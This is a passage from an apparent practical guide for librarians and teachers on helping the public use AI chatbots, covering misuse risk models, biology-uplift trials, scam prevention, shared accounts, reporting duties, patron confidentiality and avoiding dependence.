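Whether help raises or lowers the risk depends on how large these effects are. A simple model multiplies four quantities:

expected misuse = people served × share with harmful intent × chance of success × share not stopped

A helper can make people with harmful intent more capable and still lower the risk of misuse, if the helper also causes enough of them to be stopped. Suppose that such people, using a chatbot alone, would each have a 1% chance of success if nobody stopped them, and that the provider's safeguards or something else stops 10% of them. Then 1% × 0.9, or 0.9%, succeed. Now suppose that an attentive helper doubles the chance of success to 2% but raises the share stopped to 60%. Then 2% × 0.4, or 0.8%, succeed.

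Help does no net harm as long as the new chance of success × 0.4 is no more than the old chance × 0.9. The chance of success can therefore rise to 2.25 times its old level (0.9 ÷ 0.4), from 1% to 2.25%, before the helper makes things worse. If she doubles it to 2%, she has to stop at least 55% of ill-intentioned people to avoid increasing misuse. If she stops only half, misuse rises from 0.9% to 1%.

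Wider access lowers the break-even point. If her service also brings in a fifth more people with harmful intent, the break-even point is about a 1.9-fold increase in the chance of success, so doubling that chance is too much.

Now suppose the library leaves a paid chatbot logged in on a computer in a back room, with a sheet of good prompts beside it. The tool and the prompts double the chance of success, as the helper did. But nobody at the library sees the requests and the provider can't tell the users apart, so the share of attempts that are stopped falls from 10% to 5%.

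| | Chance of success | Share stopped | Misuse per ill-intentioned person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone with a chatbot | 1% | 10% | 0.9% |
| With an attentive helper | 2% | 60% | 0.8% |
| Unwatched shared account | 2% | 5% | 1.9% |

If a library serves 10,000 people a year and one in 1,000 means harm, it serves ten such people a year. Using a chatbot on their own, those ten would cause about 0.09 cases a year, or one every 11 years. With the attentive helper, they would cause one every 12 or 13 years. If the shared account also gave five more such people a tool they would not otherwise have had, the library could expect a case every three or four years.

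The model assumes that everyone helpers stop is stopped for good, which favors helpers. If half of the 60% go home and try alone, they add about 0.27 percentage points, bringing the total to 1.07%, which is worse than no help at all. The people helpers stop may also be the ones least likely to have succeeded. The model also counts every misuse equally, although a poisoning does far more harm than a forged sick note.

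Libraries can count the people they serve, but nobody seems to have measured how many patrons mean harm, how much a helper improves their chances of succeeding, how many the helper stops, or how many try again elsewhere. The numbers above therefore can't show that helpers reduce misuse, but they do show that a helper's attention matters a great deal and that providing access without it is the riskiest arrangement.

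### What a laboratory trial found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI itself improves a beginner's chances in one dangerous field. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used is not known to cause disease.

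Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, so AI gave no significant advantage. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. That difference just missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

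That interval includes both no effect and more than a doubling. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 tracked steps, more people reached the step with AI than without it.

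The trial did not test the effect of helpers. Participants worked without human guidance, and the researchers blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask for any. But people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so a librarian who just gets someone to use a chatbot more may add little. Hong and colleagues suspect that beginners could not recognise wrong answers or know what to ask next. Someone with laboratory experience could help with both. A biology teacher could therefore help a beginner far more in this field than a librarian could, and has more reason to think about what a pupil's question is for.

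Skill with prompts may matter more for work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The AI models alone often did better than the novices using them, which means the novices were not getting the most out of the models. A helper who is good with chatbots could close some of that gap without knowing any biology.

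The break-even point in the invented example is 2.25, so an uplift of 1.4 would be below it and 4.16 would be well above it. But both studies compare AI to the internet, while the model requires comparing AI with a helper to AI without one.

Newer models may give beginners more help in the laboratory too. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of the trial's transcripts by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND. The mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, and 2026 models did better. So lack of laboratory practice was not the only reason participants failed. In reflections on the trial published by METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, one researcher noted that such in-depth studies often don't fit into companies' release schedules. By the time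 the results came out, the companies had newer models.

Some evidence points the other way. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory. Those researchers are trained scientists, though, and beginners may get more help because they have more to learn. The trial also switched off the extra filters that companies use to block dangerous biology, so a member of the public might get less help than its participants did. Today's models would probably give a beginner more than 1.4 times the success if they answered freely, but nobody has repeated the trial.

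Even a rare misuse of AI to make a pathogen or a weapon could matter more than all other misuses. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift in wet lab skill, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. A librarian will almost certainly never meet someone trying to cause one. If a request seems to involve making a pathogen or a weapon, she should stop helping and tell a manager, since she can't judge the biology.

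### Which misuse providers find

AI companies' reports on misuse are a poor guide to how common each kind is. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and the copying of its models' abilities. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, and says they "aren't typical misuse".

OpenAI made 126,597 reports to America's National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. This is the number of reports, not the number of offenders. American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material they find, so they count it much more carefully than they count, for example, forged references.

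Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common use was writing malware and other attack tools, and 67.3% of the accounts were used for this, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Because the study covered only banned accounts, it shows what attackers do with AI but not how many users are attackers.

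Influence operations appear often in the reports but don't always reach many people. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who built an elaborate website for a supposed Israeli think tank but apparently reached relatively small audiences. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States.

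Fraud is the misuse that matters most to a help desk because each operation needs many targets. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio that had built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI characters talked to at least 25,000 people. Library staff are far more likely to meet one of those people than anyone from the studio.

### Helping people avoid scams

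OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) divides a typical scam into a ping (making contact), a zing (stirring up a strong emotion such as love or fear) and a sting (asking for money). A helper can usefully interrupt at any stage before the payment, and the zing is often when someone shows the message to a person they trust.

Scammers know this, so they try to keep victims from talking to other people. One group in the report posed as law firms that could recover money people had already lost to fraud. It made fake bar association cards and confidentiality agreements meant to discourage victims from seeking outside help. It promised to charge nothing until it had recovered everything, then asked for deposits and a 15% "service fee" in advance. The FBI warned that the operation targeted older people in particular. If an elderly man tells a librarian that he isn't supposed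 to discuss his lawyer's offer, she has good reason to ask him about it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes the same pressures in a Cambodian network that ran romance, investment, gambling and fake-police scams at once. The network's messages promised "risk-free" returns, told people to keep conversations secret and urged them to act before a bonus expired. Some of the people sending such messages may be trafficking victims held in compounds and forced to work.

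Helpers should teach people to look at what a message asks them to do, because its style is becoming less useful for spotting scams. Scammers have told ChatGPT to remove long dashes from their messages, probably because people associate them with AI. A live video call doesn't prove much either. One dating-app studio used AI characters for most of the conversation and paid real people to make the video calls.

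For a patron with a suspicious message, a helper can:

- ask what the sender wants, by when, and whether the sender asked for secrecy;
- find the organisation's phone number independently and ring it with the patron;
- suggest waiting a day before any payment to someone the patron has never met.

A chatbot can give a second opinion on a suspicious message once the patron has removed personal details. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, estimated in October 2025 that people used it to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it for scams. The estimate counts uses, not money saved or stolen, and one scammer's conversation may produce a message that reaches thousands of people. The patron should take a warning seriously but not rely on reassurance, since he could lose his savings if the chatbot misses a scam, while a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary phone call.

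If he has already paid, he should ring his bank immediately, using the number on his card, and then report the fraud to the police. The helper should also warn him that someone may soon offer to get the money back for a fee.

The misuse model leaves out this protection because it counts only harm by the people a library serves. In the example, patrons working with an attentive helper caused about 0.08 cases a year. If she prevented one scam of similar size each year, she would prevent more than 12 times as much harm as they caused.

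### Shared accounts and who asked

Anthropic's September report describes an account that looked like a single user but belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A library's shared login is a harmless version of the same arrangement, but it also makes it hard for the provider to tell one user from another.

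Providers look for patterns across messages. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a message can seem harmless until reviewers see it with others from the same conversation or earlier ones. On a shared account, a novelist might ask about poisons and a divorced man might ask how to find his former wife's new address. Their questions could look like one person planning a murder. A real plan could also go unnoticed if its steps were scattered among fifty other people's questions about homework and recipes.

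If the police trace a threat to a shared library account, the library may not know who sent it. Recording who used each computer and when would solve this, but it would also give the library a log of everyone who had asked a chatbot about an illness or a divorce. Individual accounts work better, because the provider can follow one person's conversations and the library needs no log. Sessions without a login also hide who asked, but they keep each person's questions separate.

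### What librarians keep confidential

Librarians have reasons to be wary of such logs. In 1970, US Treasury agents asked libraries in several cities for the names of people who had borrowed books about explosives, and the American Library Association responded with a policy on keeping records confidential. In the 1980s, FBI agents asked staff at technical libraries in New York and elsewhere to look out for readers who might be Soviet spies. After the September 2001 attacks, the Patriot Act made it easier for the FBI to obtain records in secret.

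A case like one from 2005 could arise with AI. The FBI demanded records from a Connecticut library consortium about who had used a particular internet address during a 45-minute period, and forbade the librarians to tell anyone. Four of them went to court, and the FBI eventually dropped both the gag order and the demand. A library that kept no such records would have had nothing to hand over.

Almost every American state has a law that protects library records, usually by requiring a court order or the patron's consent before the library releases them. The laws differ on whether they cover what a librarian hears from a patron or sees on the patron's screen. They mainly restrict the release of records and generally don't stop a librarian from calling the police when someone is in danger. A library should ask its lawyer about its state's law in advance. Staff should send any officer who asks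 for records to the director, because a desk assistant can't tell whether a warrant is valid.

The police can avoid the library entirely by asking the provider. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* and its newer figures show how quickly such requests have grown:

| Requests to OpenAI from governments | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| For account information but not content | 224 | 620 |
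| For content | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 28 |

In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests but only one of the ten emergency requests. These numbers are small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but they mean a librarian can't promise a patron that his conversation will stay private just because the library deletes its own copy.

### When the law requires a report

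Teachers have less freedom to keep secrets. American states require them to report suspected abuse or neglect of a child, normally to a child-protection agency or the police. They need a reasonable suspicion, not proof, and they should leave the investigation to others. In many states, telling the head teacher is not enough, because the duty belongs to the person who has the suspicion. Some states, including Texas and New Jersey, extend the duty to every adult, so a volunteer at a library homework club there must report too.

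AI can bring such suspicions to light in new ways. For example, a teacher may find a chatbot conversation on a school laptop in which a pupil says something worrying about an uncle. The teacher should take this as seriously as if the pupil had said it in person, even though it might turn out to be made up. Teachers also shouldn't promise to keep a secret before they know what it is.

Pupils may also use AI to make a nude image of a classmate, which can count as child sexual abuse material even though it is fake. A teacher who sees such an image should not copy it or email it to a colleague, because that could itself be an offence. She should note what she saw, secure the device if school rules allow, and immediately tell the person responsible for child protection. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs a free service that can help the child get the image taken down.

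IT technicians usually owe customers confidentiality, but about a dozen American states, including Illinois and Texas, require them to report child sexual abuse images that they come across at work. These laws generally don't require anyone to search. Court records in a California case, which prosecutors dropped in 2017, showed that the FBI had paid technicians at a repair centre run by the retailer Best Buy. A court may treat a technician as working for the police if he looks through a customer's files in the hope of a reward, rather than just reporting what he saw while recovering them.

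Where no such law applies, a technician who reads a customer's hostile chatbot conversation about their boss normally has no legal duty to report it. He should still call the police if it contains a specific, believable threat, but if it contains only anger, he should close it and finish the repair.

### When providers alert the police

A helper may hope that the provider will deal with a dangerous user. OpenAI's automated systems flag worrying conversations, and trained staff review them in context. OpenAI tells the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others, and the user need not have named a target, a method and a time. It made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026, but published no earlier figure for comparison and did not disclose how many led to charges (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

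One referral concerned a farmer in Brazil, whom the authorities accuse of discussing with ChatGPT over two months how to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to keep away from the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. But the missing replies could show whether he was planning a crime or, for example, writing a story.

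Providers also miss cases. OpenAI banned an account in June 2025 without alerting the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for this to the people of Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, where a mass shooting took place in 2026 (Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes his apology). According to Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026), Anthropic reported two conversations to the police within six weeks in late 2026. Brinsa found no published threshold for either report.

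A helper who sees a real danger should report it herself rather than assume the company has. She should also tell people, before they type anything very private, that company staff may read a conversation if the system flags it. OpenAI plans to publish a report on its safeguards every six months from early 2027, which may make it clearer how often staff read flagged conversations.

### Telling curiosity from danger

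Most questions that sound alarming come from people who are curious, frightened or doing homework. A helper should therefore respond to signs of harmful intent, not to the subject alone.

| What the helper notices | Example | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| An alarming subject and nothing more | A student asks how a famous poisoner avoided suspicion | Helps as usual and keeps no record of who asked |
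| A target, a deception or an effort to hide the purpose | A man wants a letter that appears to come from the police, to get a woman's address | Stops that task, asks about it, declines the harmful part and tells a manager the same day |
| A believable threat of serious harm soon | He says he is going to the woman's house tonight and has a knife | Moves away from him, rings the emergency number and then tells a manager |

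Cases in the middle row need the most judgement. She can start with an ordinary question, such as "Who is the letter for?" A good answer may settle the matter, but if he is evasive, she has a reason to decline. If she is still worried, she should talk to a colleague, who may know something she doesn't. Any note she writes should record what she saw and heard, not her theory about him or a list of what else he has read. It should go only to the person who has to decide what happens next.

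A helper who is legally required to report suspected child abuse must do so without waiting for this kind of discussion. Someone who may be about to hurt himself also needs help immediately, and a crisis line is often a better first call than the police.

A helper who calls the police too readily will mostly report innocent people, much as a chatbot's safeguard mostly catches innocent users. If one in 1,000 people who ask about an alarming subject means harm, and staff report 60% of the dangerous people and 2% of the others, they will report about 33 innocent people for every dangerous one. The police could then question any of those innocent people about something like a school project. Staff may also find the same question more frightening from a young man with a foreign accent than from a retired chemist, so a helper should ask herself whether she would worry if someone else had asked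 it.

Suspicion also affects people whom nobody reports. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after June 2013, when the public learned how much the National Security Agency was monitoring online. Asking a librarian differs from reading an encyclopedia at home because the librarian can at least explain what she will keep private.

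Chen (2026), in *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*, reports that OpenAI's new limits on giving teenagers practical information about weapons apply even to a question that "appears harmless". The company can't see who is asking, and answering the wrong teenager could be terrible. But the limits will also turn away a 15-year-old from a hunting family who wants to know how to store a rifle safely. A librarian who has talked to her for two minutes can find her the state's hunter-safety handbook.

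## Helping without creating dependence

Many people who ask for help with AI come back for more. They become dependent if they can't or won't do without a tool or a helper when they would want or need to. Suppose a retired bus driver visits the library every Tuesday so that a librarian can help him use a chatbot to write to the council, his landlord or the gas company. After three months he still waits for her to open the page and type. He is dependent on her because he would like to manage by himself but can't.

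### Three kinds of dependence

People can depend on a chatbot to think for them, on a chatbot for company, or on the helper who operates it.

| Dependence on | Signs | What the helper can do |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot, for thinking | A pupil can't start an essay without it, or can't explain the one she handed in | Have her do part of the work alone and use the chatbot for hints |
| A chatbot, for company | A student talks to it late into the night, drops his friends, or panics when it is unavailable | Ask how he is, and help him find people to talk to as well |
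| The helper | A visitor brings the same task every week and waits for someone else to type | Hand over the steps a few at a time |

A remedy for one kind of dependence can cause another. If the librarian tells the bus driver to ask the chatbot whenever he gets stuck, he will need her less, but he may stop working out for himself what he wants to tell the council.

People can use AI heavily without depending on it. A translator may use it all day and still work well without it, only more slowly. Dependence also differs from overreliance, which means trusting AI's output too much. A student can catch every mistake a chatbot makes and still be unable to begin an essay without it.

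### When lasting reliance is acceptable

A blind man may use an app to read his post for the rest of his life, just as a short-sighted man wears glasses, and a helper who tried to teach him to manage without it would not be helping him. The American Library Association counts reducing barriers for underserved people among the public purposes that can justify a library's use of AI.

A helper can judge whether someone's lasting reliance on an AI tool is acceptable by asking whether the person would endorse it after thinking about its downsides, and what would happen if the tool failed or changed.

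Whether someone would endorse relying on AI depends on what they want. The bus driver may only want the council to mend a street light, and if he doesn't care about learning to write letters, that is his choice. A pupil wants to finish her homework tonight, but she also wants to pass an exam in June, when she won't have the chatbot. People sometimes endorse a habit because they can no longer imagine life without it, so a helper might ask what they would like to be able to do alone in a year. Teachers and parents have to answer partly on a child's behalf.

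The question about failure matters because somebody else controls the tool. A provider can raise the price, retire a model or change what the tool will answer. The blind man might be happy to rely on his app and still be in trouble if it stops working on the day a hospital letter arrives. He can keep using it as much as he does now, but he needs a backup, such as a second app or a neighbour who can read to him. If he would rather not rely on the app and its failure would hurt him, the helper should start looking for an alternative with him now.

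Libraries can become dependent on AI too. The American Library Association warns against automating so much that staff lose skills and the library relies on systems that vendors control. A branch where nobody can search the catalogue without an AI assistant has no backup when the assistant goes down.

### A mathematics trial in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on dependence in learning. The researchers gave nearly 1,000 high-school pupils different kinds of help with mathematics, then took the help away. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment took place at a large school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023, with about 50 classes in grades nine to eleven and four 90-minute sessions.

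Some pupils practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but had instructions to guide pupils without giving them the answer. Teachers contributed to those instructions. A third group practised without AI. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

| Compared with pupils who never had AI | Grades during practice | Grades in the exam |
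|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | Most of the loss avoided |

These percentages are relative. If the pupils without AI had averaged 60 marks in the exam, a 17% reduction would leave the GPT Base group with about 50. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice. A pupil who asks for the answer and copies it finishes the exercise without practising the mathematics.

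Pupils who used GPT Tutor did more than twice as well in practice as pupils without AI, but *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cautions that the trial doesn't show they learned more. The tutor's safeguards limited a loss of learning. Judged by practice grades alone, both chatbots would have looked like a great success, so a teacher also needs to see what pupils can do without a chatbot.

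The trial covered four sessions at one school, and pupils took the exam after the practice period, so it can't show whether the harm lasted. But it shows that the same model can have quite different effects depending on how the adults set it up.

### A teacher-guided programme in Nigeria

In Nigeria, adults also guided pupils as they used a chatbot. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a World Bank programme at nine public schools in Benin City in June and July 2024. First-year senior secondary pupils, typically aged 15, could attend twelve 90-minute after-school sessions to improve their English with Microsoft Copilot, which also ran on GPT-4.

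The teachers had three days of training. In their first session with pupils, they showed them how to use Copilot and warned them about fabrications and relying on it too much. The teacher began every later session with a prompt asking Copilot to act as a tutor and not simply provide answers. Pupils then worked in pairs at a shared computer, while the teacher walked round and kept them on the subject but didn't teach directly. At the end, the class discussed what they had learned and what had gone wrong.

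Afterwards, pupils took a pencil-and-paper test. Those randomly selected for the programme scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than those who weren't, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher in the school's own English exam, which covered material beyond the programme.

The two trials made different comparisons, so they don't show that the teachers turned a harmful tool into a helpful one. In Turkey, the pupils without AI spent the same sessions practising mathematics, whereas in Nigeria the comparison group had no after-school sessions. At the average attendance rate of 72%, the selected pupils in Nigeria got about 13 extra hours of supervised English, which could explain some or all of the gain. A fairer test would give both groups the teacher and the sessions, but only one group the chatbot.

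The final test was also missed by 36% of pupils in the programme and half of the comparison group. The researchers calculated how far this could have distorted the result and still found a positive effect. Leaving out the largest school cut the effect on the whole test, which also covered AI and digital skills, from 0.31 standard deviations to 0.16. San Martin and Sajid (2025) reproduced every table and figure in a review for the World Bank, which has the same title as the paper. This confirms the calculations but doesn't correct for the missing pupils or the extra hours.

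The result still suggests that regular use of a chatbot doesn't always make pupils dependent on it, since these pupils did better working on paper after six weeks with one. But pupils who already did well, and those from better-off families, gained most. For many of the poorer pupils, this was one of their first experiences of computers. A teacher who runs such a session should therefore spend more time with pairs who are still learning to use the keyboard.

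### Trials published in 2026

A better answer doesn't help a pupil learn if they only copy it. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, an analysis that combined many earlier studies, found no significant difference in learning between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. Pupils now use much better models than either, so this is only weak evidence about current ones.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI, but once they lost it, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had worked without it. Liu suggests that people who get instant answers come to expect them, and so get less practice at being stuck. If so, a helper who always steps in immediately may have a similar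 effect.

In a university course on mathematical proof, by contrast, AI neither helped nor clearly harmed students once they had to work alone. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), researchers randomly gave 75 students early access to an AI system while 78 waited. The early group scored 2.56 points higher on homework, adjusted for earlier results. On a midterm exam without AI, they averaged 69.95 and the others 71.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

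A trial in English schools had a better result. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared an AI tutoring platform, Medly, with pupils' usual revision for GCSE science. Pupils offered Medly averaged 13.95 marks in a later test, while the others averaged 11.39. But 31% of the 929 pupils who started didn't take that test, and more dropped out of the usual-revision group, so the real benefit could be smaller or larger. The Google and Eedi trial, in which human tutors checked every message, also found no sign of harm to later work.

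Restricting AI isn't always better. One of several trials in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) involved 334 university students in Berlin who studied economics from a textbook. Some had only the textbook, some could also use an AI tutor throughout, and some had to read alone for ten minutes before using the tutor. In an exam without AI, students with unlimited access scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than the textbook-only group. Those who had to wait scored 0.13 higher, which wasn't statistically significant. So the popular rule that students should always struggle before they ask for help may be wrong, at least when the tool explains a text instead of solving a problem for them.

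Teachers have more reason to care about what the tool does for the pupil. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of mentoring for disadvantaged students, concludes that AI can help them manage their own learning if it is barred from answering for them and concentrates on strategy and reflection. A pupil can get some of this from any chatbot by typing, "Give me one hint at a time, and don't tell me the answer," but she can also delete that instruction when she gets tired. The teacher should therefore finish by having her close the chatbot and solve a similar problem on paper, so that she finds out before the exam if she can't do it alone.

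### Chatbots as company

People also turn to chatbots for company. The polling firm Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries in the summer of 2026. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 33% of respondents had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Gault gives the sample size as more than 16,000, while *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) gives it as 15,925.

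Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. The researchers said they couldn't tell whether lonely people turn to AI, AI affects people's social lives, or something else explains the link. A large gap can appear even if chatbots make nobody lonely. Suppose, for example, that 200 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and half of them try an AI companion, compared with 29% of the other 800. About 33% of the whole group would then have used one, as in the survey. Among the users, 30% would be lonely, compared with 15% of everyone else.

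A third factor could produce the same pattern. For example, a boy who has just moved to a new town may be lonely and also have more empty evenings to fill with a chatbot. The researchers also used non-random online samples in 14 of the 16 countries, so the figures may not hold for all young people there.

Following the same people over time is more informative, because researchers can see whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. The researchers also recorded major life events, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). That article concludes that talking to a chatbot does not make people less lonely, and its headline makes the stronger claim that a chatbot will make readers lonelier. The study gives some reason to worry about that,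 but the researchers didn't assign anyone to use a chatbot, so people who started using one may have differed from the others in ways that nobody measured.

Adults do this too. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with AI models. Some preferred the AI to people and would be unhappy to lose it. They could lose it without warning, since a provider can change a chatbot's manner in an update. Someone who confides in a chatbot every night should know this beforehand, and a helper can tell him without criticising the habit.

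### What to do about heavy use

A teacher might notice that a boy falls asleep in class and talks about a chatbot as his best friend. She can ask him privately how things are going and what he likes about the chatbot. She should listen for anything it has replaced. If he still plays football and sees his friends, she may not need to do anything. If he has stopped both, she should speak to the school counsellor and perhaps his parents, depending on the school's rules. She shouldn't diagnose him, insist on reading his conversations or make fun of him in front of the class.

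A librarian has less standing to step in, particularly with an adult. If she notices an affectionate conversation on a patron's screen, it is none of her business. If he brings it up, or asks her to help him set up a companion app, she can ask what he hopes to get from it and explain what data the provider keeps. She can also mention ways to meet people at the library, such as a chess club. The American Library Association includes effects on mental health among the risks that AI lessons should cover, so she can also raise the subject in a workshop, where patrons can learn about it without disclosing their own use.

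Librarians and teachers should not try to make someone stop using a chatbot overnight, because it may be all he has to talk to. It is usually safer to help him find people to talk to first, and let him decide later whether to keep using the chatbot. If he talks about suicide, he needs a crisis line and someone to stay with him, whatever role the chatbot has played.

The Gallup survey suggests that helpers could make a difference. Young people with no close friends of any kind were also notably likely to have no trusted adult outside the family, even after the researchers allowed for how well they got on with their parents. Weekly in-person group activities were also associated with higher wellbeing. These too are only associations, so they don't prove that a kind librarian or a homework club prevents loneliness. But both are inexpensive and very unlikely to do harm, whereas banning a chatbot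 might.

### Handing over in three visits

The bus driver depends on the librarian to use AI, much as people have long depended on others to go online. Sambasivan and colleagues distinguish help with the request from help with the result. The librarian can let the bus driver take over checking the result first, because he has dealt with the council for 40 years and can probably judge a draft letter long before he is comfortable writing a prompt.

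Doing a task for someone can also make them worse at it. In 1982 Jerry Avorn and Ellen Langer published a trial in which 72 nursing-home residents worked on a simple jigsaw puzzle. Residents who received hands-on help got worse at it, while those who received only encouragement improved. A jigsaw is very different from a chatbot, but the librarian who takes the mouse to save time may teach the bus driver that he can't use the chatbot himself.

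She can withdraw her help over three visits. She should tell him the plan at the start so that he doesn't think she is tired of him.

| Visit | What he does | What she does | He is ready to move on when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Demonstrate | Watches and writes the steps on a card in his own words | Works through an example with no private details, explaining each step | He can tell her what comes next |
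| 2. Share the keyboard | Types his request and reads the draft | Handles the steps he hasn't learned, such as signing in and saving | He needs only a reminder or two |
| 3. Watch | Writes a different letter from start to finish | Speaks only if he asks or is about to do something harmful | He finishes and can say which facts he needs to check |

On the second visit, the hardest thing for her is to wait. If he stops, she can count silently to ten and then ask what he thinks the next step is. On the third visit, he needs to work on a new letter, because otherwise he may only be repeating what he did last week. She should also have him write the first two sentences before he opens the chatbot, so that he doesn't come to depend on it instead of her.

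Three visits is only an example, and some people will need eight. Someone with memory loss may never reach the last stage, and the man who lost the use of his hands after a stroke may want a person to type for him permanently. Both can reasonably endorse continuing to rely on help. The woman with the benefits appeal shouldn't have to learn under a deadline, so the librarian should help her fully now and offer to teach her later, with a less important task.

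People may also need help again if their health declines, like some of the older Finns in Hänninen and colleagues' study, so the library can't refuse to help them after the third visit. The bus driver may have been coming on Tuesdays partly for the conversation. If so, he will need another reason to come, and the librarian could ask him to help at the next session for beginners.

### The queue at the desk

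Librarians may object that they are under pressure to do tasks for people when the desk is busy. With six people waiting, a librarian can finish a bus driver's letter in 10 minutes or spend 25 teaching him to write it. If her manager counts how many people she serves in an hour, teaching makes her look slow.

For a visitor who comes once, the objection is right, and the librarian should just help him. For a regular, the answer depends on how often he will return. Suppose that doing the letter for him takes ten minutes every time, while the three teaching visits take 25, 20 and 15 minutes and each later visit takes two. After seven visits, she has spent 68 minutes with him if she taught him, compared with 70 if she did the letters herself. After a year of 50 visits, the totals are about two and a half hours and more than eight.

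Teaching won't always work. If only half of the people she teaches learn to manage alone and the rest still need ten minutes a visit, she starts to save time, on average, at the eleventh visit. These times are invented, but a library can find its own by timing a few sessions. It can also estimate how often people return with the same task without recording what they wrote, for example by asking staff once a month which tasks they keep helping with. A manager who looks only at the length of the queue will miss these repeat visits, which are part of the reason it is long.

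The people waiting behind the bus driver also have a fair claim on the librarian's time, and it would be wrong to make a woman with an eviction notice wait while he looks for the question mark. The librarian can help him finish today's letter quickly and book his first lesson for Wednesday at ten, when the library is quiet. If three other regulars want lessons too, she can teach all four together.

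## Teaching people how far to trust AI

Once the bus driver can use the chatbot to write to the council by himself, no librarian will be with him when it gets something wrong, so he will have to decide which answers to use and which to check. If he and three other regulars have a lesson together on Wednesday morning, how to make that decision may be the most useful thing the librarian can teach them.

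Telling people to be careful, as many chatbots already do with a line such as "AI can make mistakes", may only lead them to use fewer answers, good and bad alike, without getting better at telling which are which. To find out what a lesson has done, a librarian or teacher has to measure how well people tell good answers from bad ones, as well as how wary they feel.

### Overtrust, undertrust and judgement

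Calibrated trust in a tool matches how often it is right on the kind of task at hand. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, describe two ways trust can be miscalibrated. Overtrust is confidence that a system doesn't deserve, and undertrust is rejecting a reliable system. They argue that schools should make calibrated trust an explicit goal of teaching about AI, and they propose a framework for doing so but don't test it.

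A helper can measure calibration by showing people a set of answers and asking how likely each one is to be right. She then works out the gap:

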